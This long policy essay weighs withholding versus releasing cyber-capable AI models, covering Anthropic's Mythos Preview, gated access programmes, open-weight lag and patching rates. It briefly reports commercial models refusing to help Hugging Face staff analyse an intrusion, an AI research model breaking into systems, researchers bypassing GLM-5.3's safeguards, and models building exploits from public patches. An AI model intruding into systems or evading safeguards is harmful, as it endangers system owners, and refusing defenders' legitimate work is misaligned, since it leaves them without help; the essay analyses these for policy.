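When both sides get the better model, the defender's patch arrives sooner but trails the exploit by about three weeks instead of one and a half. The defender finishes first only with a head start. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't provide one, so this supports gated access over a complete embargo.

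In Landolt and colleagues' full mathematical model, which has two flaws, the best policy was to give defenders the AI model about 168 days before everyone else. This cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. The researchers did not measure the weekly chances but had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from test results. They also had no public data on what a delay costs a lab, so they picked a value, and the 168-day figure depends on it. The finding that some head start helps is more robust. In a simpler version with one flaw, a head start remained the best policy in 95% of the runs in which they varied their estimates for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

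The actual value of s depends on how long rivals take to catch up and how quickly defenders use their head start, because giving partners the model prevents no harm unless they ship patches.

### What people lose while they wait

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic's decision to restrict it affected more than security work. Maintainers outside the programme couldn't use it to find flaws, scientists couldn't use it in their research, and ordinary users kept working with a weaker model. Willison, who had no access, called this bad news for outsiders but thought it was a reasonable trade for giving trusted teams extra time.

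Some people would settle such trade-offs by favoring safety when the evidence is uncertain. In environmental policy this is called the precautionary principle, and Sunstein quotes a mild and a strong version of it. Under the mild version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because of scientific uncertainty. The strong version, from the Wingspread Declaration that a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

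Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because every choice creates some risk. Suppose a lab is allowed to release a model only after proving that nobody will use it to cause serious harm. It can't prove that, so it withholds the model. But criminals may break into a hospital through a flaw that the hospital's staff would have found with the model, or a researcher may discover a treatment a year later than necessary. If the lab also has to prove that none of this will happen, it isn't allowed to withhold the model either.

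According to Sunstein, people overlook this problem partly because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and partly because they focus on risks that come easily to mind. If thieves used a newly released model to rob a bank, the robbery would be widely reported, while a flaw that stayed unfixed because a volunteer lacked access to the model would go unnoticed. A lab worried about its reputation will probably underestimate B for the same reason.

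The objection is much weaker against the Rio version, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires asking what it costs. The decision rule also requires weighing costs against benefits, as long as B includes the break-ins and illnesses that the model would have prevented. Counting them can change whether a delay is justified. If they raised B in the invented example from $200 million to $350 million a month, a two-month delay would cost $700 million, more than the $600 million of harm it prevents when s = 0.3.

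### Cheaper measures

Instead of withholding a model, a lab can release it with safeguards. Most users then get most of the benefit straight away, and the lab doesn't have to decide which organisations deserve early access. If the safeguards work, withholding the model is hard to justify.

Safeguards can also stop defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later identified one of its own research models, running in tests with reduced safeguards, as the main source of the intrusion. Commey recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder.

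Skilled attackers can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, but the safeguards may still be worth including if they discourage people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights in 31.3%, permanently restricting access in 18.3%, and publishing the weights immediately with very few safeguards in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions for illustration, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right.

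In the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse, permanent restriction was the best policy 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.2% in the cases with the most. Early access for defenders, the policy closest to a temporary restriction, was best in almost a third of all cases. Anthropic didn't trust its safeguards in April. A lab in that position that also expects a lot of opportunistic misuse has a reasonable case for holding its model back until the safeguards improve.

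### When waiting brings information

A delay can also help a lab make a better decision. Economists use the term *quasi-option value* for what someone gains by postponing an irreversible choice while information arrives. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea, and Claude Henry developed it the same year. In a standard example, a country might clear a forest for farming. It can clear the forest next year if the forest turns out to hold nothing special, but it can't bring back a forest it has already cleared.

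Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open-weight model would bring benefits of $200 million a month for a year, or $2.4 billion in total, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so publishing now is worth a net $0.4 billion, which is better than the zero from never publishing.

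Now suppose that two months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The lab would then publish the model only if it were safe, with ten months of benefits left, worth $2 billion. Since there is a 90% chance that the model is safe, waiting is worth 0.9 × $2 billion, or $1.8 billion. The quasi-option value is $1.4 billion, the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the best choice the lab could commit to today.

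If the lab learns nothing from the tests, it faces the same 10% danger two months later with only $2 billion of benefits left. Publishing is then worth nothing, and the delay has wasted $0.4 billion. Most real tests are neither useless nor perfect. With these figures, tests that never flag a safe model as dangerous must catch a dangerous one at least 22% of the time to justify the wait.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three necessary conditions for delaying a decision to have quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility, and a chance to learn by waiting. That value is much smaller for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw the model if problems emerge.

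Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can be a mistake. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress that an irreversible step may still be right if its benefits are large enough. In the example, if the chance of danger were only 1%, publishing immediately would be worth $2.2 billion, compared with $1.98 billion for waiting for perfect tests.

The argument also depends on whether a lab can learn about harms without releasing the model. Fisher and Hanemann explain that botanists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company has to drill to find out how much oil a field holds. A lab can test in private whether its model builds exploits, but it may not learn how criminals would use the model, or how well its safeguards withstand them, until some of the public has access. Gans finds that when harms show up only in real use, learning about them can be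 a reason to adopt AI faster, especially if people can stop using it later.

A gradual release can give a lab some of what it would learn by waiting and some of what it would learn by expanding access. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns in both ways but can't reverse the expansion of its technology. The paper recommends that a regulator limit how fast the company may expand, and tighten or relax that limit as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this limit gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far its interests differ from everyone else's. Staged release follows similar logic, except that the lab usually sets its own limit.

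Koh and Sanguanmoo also note that waiting can help if people use the time to make the technology less dangerous. Even if a lab learns nothing new about its model during a two-month delay, the delay may be worthwhile if software companies spend it fixing the flaws the model found. In the decision rule, those repairs increase s.

### The lab's own costs and benefits

The decision rule includes everyone's gains and losses, but a company mostly considers its own. In the earlier example with s = 0.3, the two-month delay prevents $600 million of expected harm and costs society $400 million, for a net gain of $200 million. If the lab would have made a profit of $50 million a month from the model, the delay costs it $100 million. If it would also bear 5% of any harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the delay saves it $30 million, leaving it $70 million worse off. The lab would have to bear about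 17% of the harm to break even.

Landolt and colleagues therefore warn that a lab may give defenders a shorter head start than is best for society. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach a related conclusion for whole economies. They find that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI gradually when it can learn about the risks over time, but that the market gets the pace wrong when companies do not bear all the damage. Making labs liable for more of the harm would bring their decisions closer to what is best for society, though it may be hard to prove in court which model an attacker used.

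A lab can also gain from restricting a model. According to Commey, controlled access protects subscription income, keeps customers dependent on the company, and lets it collect data on how they use the model. The lab gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Publicity may be another benefit. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic in the long run. The company was then worth around $380 billion and reportedly preparing to list its shares.

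If such gains were worth $100 million in the invented example, they would cancel the lost profit. The lab would then hold the model back even with s = 0.1, even though society would be $200 million better off with immediate release. Private incentives can also favour too much openness. A company may publish its weights to weaken a competitor or to make its model the industry standard, while other people are harmed by the misuse. A lab's decision to restrict or release a model is therefore poor evidence that the decision is good for everyone else.

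### When rivals release

Suppose one lab holds a model back for two months and a rival releases an equally capable one after the first month. Attackers can then use the rival's model, so the second month of restriction prevents very little misuse. It also does the public little harm, because ordinary users can switch too. But the lab that held back loses those customers for almost no safety benefit. A lab that expects this may decide not to restrict its model at all.

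Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model AI development as a race between two teams. Each team can follow safety precautions, which take time and money, or skip them and risk a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, and the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, competition pushes both teams towards skipping the precautions even though they would do better if both were careful. Above that range, being careful is in each team's own interest, and below it, the teams do better by taking the risk.

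In this model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. Cyberattacks mostly hurt outsiders, so society would want caution in a wider range of cases, but teams would be just as tempted to skip precautions.

Han and colleagues propose that teams voluntarily agree to act safely, with penalties for those that sign and then cheat. Teams that refuse to sign face no penalty, which matters because punishing every risk would also discourage the risks worth taking. In their simulations, such agreements made safe conduct more common in the troublesome range than punishment alone did. A similar agreement on model releases would need a way to judge whether two companies' models are equally dangerous.

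Anthropic once promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, regardless of what its competitors did. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a newsletter article, traces this commitment to the company's original 2023 policy. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, cited competition when explaining the change to TIME. Less than two months later, the company still withheld Mythos Preview. The risk to its business was fairly low because no rival had yet released a model as good at building exploits.

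## How long the lead lasts and what defenders do with it

Anthropic did not expect to stay ahead for long. The *lead time* of a restriction is the period before others can use an equally capable model without restriction. Defenders have that long to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lead is clearly over once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can then remove its safeguards. If a rival only hosts such a model, its safeguards may hold.

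In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) made its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with earlier closed models that scored about the same, then counts the months between their release dates. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. In a simulated company network it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of just under seven months. For open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

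AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and because a model that knows how to hack can still stall by losing track of a long task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. AISI's testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may have been slightly smaller. A long attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

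AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. One reason to expect a longer wait is that Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models kept following that trend four to seven months late, they would reach Mythos Preview's level 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027.

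Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company gave selected security partners access first. By mid-September, Z.ai had made the weights public, a little over five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. They conclude that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind, but caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

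Epoch's figure puts open-weight models further behind than AISI's does, partly because Epoch counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. Counting between release dates, as AISI did, gives a gap of four to five months.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists results from Z.ai's own tests. GLM-5.3, which was available to download in September, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where the model must trigger known flaws. Anthropic's best model, Mythos 5, scored 83.8%. In a six-hour test of building exploits, which is the harder part of an attack, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

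The harder half took about two months more. Over the summer, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack on average, according to NIST, the US standards agency. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new and better-protected networks. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview was over by November, about seven months after it began.

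Future leads could be shorter. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by only 93 days on a general index of ability in early December. General ability is a rough guide to hacking skill, but Mythos Preview's skill at exploits came from general improvements.

### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

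The leading rivals caught up sooner than forecast. By October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 171 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, six points above Mythos Preview. Moonshot followed in November, and Z.ai had come close before either. Anthropic's researchers wrote on 29 September, less than four months after the forecast, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Two or three companies may not be "many", so the forecast could still prove right about the industry as a whole, but it was too optimistic for a defender who had planned on at least six months from June.

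The warning about safeguards also came true. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But researchers at Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, met no refusals when they had GLM-5.3 attack a web browser.

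In June 2026, the best open-weight models matched Claude models from the previous winter, which almost never built a working exploit on their own. Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter that month that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate about Mythos moot. Uren was right that these models were catching up but was several months early, which mattered because Anthropic had hoped to gain only a few months.

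### Whether others could already do it

The lead would have been worth much less if cheap public models could already do the same work in April. The security company Aisle tested this within days of the announcement. Its chief scientist, Fort, writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company isolated the relevant code for flaws Anthropic had showcased and asked small models to assess it.

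Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. The faulty code copied data from the network into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could take complete control of the machine. Aisle gave the faulty function to eight models, most of them open-weight, with some explanation of where the data came from. Each model answered a single request without tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

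The models got different results on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Finding it required recognizing that two numbers could be so far apart that the program compared them wrongly. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole problem and proposed nearly the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Another, Qwen3 32B, had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

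These models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Aisle had already picked the right function out of the many thousands in an operating system. Some of its requests also contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about how very large numbers behave. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve searching the whole system alone.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have got the same score. After Aisle published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the faulty and repaired versions three times each. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the other models reported a flaw in the repaired code on all three runs, so their success with the faulty version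 is little evidence that they can recognize the flaw.

The test also stopped short of an attack. Fort told the models that a full exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes, while the flaw left room for about 304, and asked how they would get around this limit. Mythos Preview had split its exploit across 15 requests. None of the small models produced that solution, but several produced others that looked plausible, though nobody at Aisle ran them to see if they worked.

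Fort replies to most of this that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Good software can pick out suspicious code, send the model follow-up questions and discard false alarms, and Anthropic used such software with Mythos Preview too. Aisle builds these systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but since mid-2025 it has also used models from several companies to find more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 projects.

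That record is better evidence than the eight-model test. It shows that experts with older models were finding serious flaws well before April, which fits the modest results on curl. It doesn't show that a cheap model can find such flaws without experts, and many would-be attackers lack that expertise.

Fort also argues that defenders rarely need exploits, because their work is mostly finding and fixing flaws. Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt this. Mythos Preview seems to have raised few false alarms partly because it could confirm a flaw by exploiting it. False alarms matter because people have to check every alarm, and in the months after April there were not nearly enough people to do it.

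### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published these results:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview reported | 23,019 |
| Those it rated high or critical in severity | 6,202 |
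| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Those that the checkers also confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Those that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The percentages are shares of the 1,752. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. The estimate holds if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones. The last two rows don't follow strictly from those above because Anthropic sent some reports unchecked to maintainers who asked for them straight away.

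Each step after the scan takes skilled human work. Someone at Anthropic or one of six outside security firms has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. By 22 May, these reviewers had reached 28% of the candidate flaws rated high or critical. The maintainer then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a high or critical flaw. Some maintainers were so overloaded, partly with poor AI-written reports from others, that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

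Anthropic gave three reasons why there were only 75 patches. Developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time was left. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. And Mythos Preview was adding work to a system that already had too much.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in data with so many dangerous flaws and so few patches. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Secrecy about unpatched flaws is normal, but because of it, outsiders could not check in June whether the explanations were true.

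A post at Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded Anthropic's totals on 22 May as 1,596 flaws of all severities reported and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%.

The 90-day explanation accounts for only part of the shortfall. Every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was past its 90 days by late August, and the 629 patches would cover only 39% of those flaws even if none were for later reports. Overload looks like the main reason for the shortfall, though unannounced fixes, which outsiders can't count, may account for some of it.

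Critics counted even fewer fixes. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, uses Anthropic's public list of individual findings. In early November the list had 37,966 entries, including 217 marked as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. Nearly 12,000 of the findings but only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September.

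Over the same two months, the patch total in Anthropic's summary figures rose by 208, from the 421 VulnCheck had noted in September to 629, compared with 15 on the list. Anthropic publishes a flaw's details only after its disclosure window closes, which may explain some of the mismatch. The German site KIberblick compared the two sets of numbers in *Glasswing* (2026) and found VulnCheck's criticism partly sound and partly a misreading. It also pointed out that neither set includes fixes companies make quietly in their own products.

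### How much maintainers can fix in time

Patching is slow even by the more favourable count, which rose from 421 to 629 in just under two months, or about 115 patches a month. At that rate maintainers would fix about 460 flaws in a four-month lead and 805 in a seven-month one, or 9% to 16% of the 5,087 that Anthropic has reported. Fixing the 4,458 still unpatched would take more than three years. Most of the 37,966 findings haven't reached a maintainer.

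The fixes probably protect people more than those percentages suggest, because maintainers deal with the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, compared with about 2% of the rest.

More checking would not necessarily speed up the patching. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand when it started a free scanning service in October. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the service, which is open to projects that ask to join. VulnCheck objects that the service moves the checking onto maintainers, and notes that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Waiting to report flaws is also risky. VulnCheck found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported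 them, so other people were finding the same flaws, and some of those people may be attackers.

Companies that own their code did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times its usual number of patches in one release. Together, the roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first month, though Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed.

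Some outside evidence supports the partners' results. Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws that 21 major organisations made public and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for the model, so some of that rise may come from people searching harder rather than from the model being better at finding flaws.

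One comparison suggests that much of this work didn't need the restricted model. In May Anthropic also launched Claude Security, which companies use to scan and repair their own code with a public model, Opus 4.7. They patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. In about twice that time, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found by Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that companies can fix their own code at once, while open-source reports have to wait for a volunteer. More paid maintainers would probably have helped open-source software more during the lead than a better model did.

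### After the patch

Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and then attack users who haven't updated. This used to take rare expertise, but when Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code.

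By the autumn an open-weight model could do some of this. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version and once needed only 12.

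The experiment has limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on building a realistic test environment, and spent a similar sum on Google Chrome without success. For the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. That should make the same method harder. Still, a criminal could afford $1,000, and most software is updated less often than Firefox, which gets weekly updates. A flaw that a maintainer fixes in the last week of a lead may be more dangerous for a while than one that nobody has noticed.

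The race between repair and attack became more visible in October, which became known as "Black October" after a rush of critical disclosures, including PHP2Shell. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI writer Lambert (2026) guessed that more people and resources were going into repairs, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, but it may equally mean that defenders had little capacity to spare.

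A few weeks before those disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3's weights had been out for over a month and little had visibly changed. Lambert thought attacks would have increased, but without a sudden jump in risk. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

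GLM-5.3 is an imperfect stand-in for a leaked Mythos Preview because it was weaker at building exploits and arrived after Anthropic's partners had spent five months repairing their products. But those repairs can't explain much of the calm in open-source software, where maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the flaws Anthropic reported. Either attackers were slow to use GLM-5.3, or the danger to open-source software was smaller than Anthropic had feared.

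## Who gets access and how a restriction ends

The organisations that Anthropic gave early access got most of the benefit of its lead, however large or small that benefit was. A lab that limits access to a model has to choose those organisations and later decide when everyone else can have it.

### Project Glasswing's terms

In April 2026, Anthropic let eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software use Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The launch partners were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this work, after which the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.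 It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the company did not publish them in its announcement. Anthropic said it chose these partners because a successful attack on any one of them could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

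A week later the partners could switch to Mythos 5, which Anthropic priced at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A job with 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens costs $1,500 with Mythos 5, down from $3,750 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic with models of this class for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. A partner that scans confidential code therefore has to let Anthropic keep a copy for that period.

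### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI instead sells one general model to everybody and relaxes the safeguards for people it has checked. In April it expanded its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. With trusted access, the same model wrote one, along with a vulnerable practice server to try it on. It would not help attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialist teams, built a tool to do so and tested it on a practice server. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable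 than GPT-5.5.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. To get Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, and OpenAI may still refuse access. Red, which covers work such as building exploits and testing networks by attacking them, is open only to approved businesses.

This makes a large difference for the strongest models. In November, Blue users still got Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards, and only Red organisations could get them with fewer refusals. A freelance researcher could therefore use a more permissive version of GPT-6 Sol but not of Astra. On 1 September OpenAI had said that Blue users would get access to Astra for advanced security work after a small group of testers, but more than two months later it was still working on that access.

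Google began in July with a pilot for governments and trusted partners, using a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google DeepMind, 2026). It launched the larger Fairwind Program on 2 September with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026) wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can exploit the same abilities. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get access first.

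According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their own security staff, must track who uses it, and may not share or resell it.

| Programme | Size | Who can join | What members get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 in June | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards |
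| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned in April | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some models, but not Astra |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Not published | Approved businesses | Specialist cyber models, and fewer refusals from Astra |
| Fairwind (Google) | More than 650 organisations in September | Organisations that pass Google's checks | Google's cyber models and, for some, Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |

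### The fairness objection

All eleven of Anthropic's launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. They could look for flaws in their own products with a model that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also sell security, so early access could help them win customers from firms outside the programme. Anthropic chose which companies got this protection, a decision people usually expect a public body to make. CSET notes that the TIME article on withheld models raised the question of who should govern access to them.

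Access can also bring the lab business. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that aren't yet Cloud customers to a page on getting started. The partners OpenAI added to Daybreak in August included Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare, which planned to use the models to protect their own customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. A small security firm without access has to compete with these partners.

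The labs' best reply is that a few suppliers write the software that almost everyone uses. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a clinic in Kenya gets the same update as a bank in New York, and neither needs access to the model. If a lab can admit only 50 organisations, choosing those with the most users probably protects the most people, including people in other countries. That choice doesn't help the clinic if the flaw is in a booking system that a local company wrote.

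The labs also have a security reason to keep the group small. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 39% with 50 members, 87% with 200, and more than 99% with 650.

In April, OpenAI said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide" who gets to defend themselves, according to Arametis' *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's identity checks give a lone researcher a way to get access, which Project Glasswing did not. But OpenAI decides who passes, and it admits only businesses to Astra, so the two companies' rules for their strongest models have become fairly similar.

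Anthropic's June expansion addressed part of the objection by adding partners from other countries and from several industries that had few members among the first 50. It did much less about how few have access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If the figure is 200,000, its 200 partners are 0.1% of them.

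Anthropic scanned the projects of volunteers who maintain open-source software and sent them reports, but few of the volunteers could use the model themselves. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its security tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the company has also committed $1 billion to help defenders, though applicants have to provide extended personal information. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites maintainers, nonprofits and infrastructure operators to apply for subsidised access but does not guarantee it.

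The objection is strongest when applied to how labs choose who gets access. Anthropic reasonably started with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but any water company it turned down in June would have had no published standard to appeal to.

### Reported access without permission

Outsiders may have gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the date given in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had been using the model without permission, and that it had gained access partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

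Bloomberg reported that the group still had access about two weeks later but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

If the report is accurate, the weak point was a contractor, and careful vetting of the 50 partners would not have helped. If so, Anthropic also failed to notice or stop the group for days, although every request went to a model it hosted. A criminal group with the same access could have built and kept many exploits in that time.

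But the reports describe people using a hosted model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. An access restriction can fail in this way and still keep out most opportunistic attackers, who have neither a friend at a contractor nor stolen information about where to look. It protects much less well against an intelligence service.

### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

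Anthropic opened Mythos-class abilities to the public on 9 June 2026, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. The public model, Claude Fable 5, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Classifiers screen its traffic for requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into another model (distillation). When a classifier detects such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is notified.

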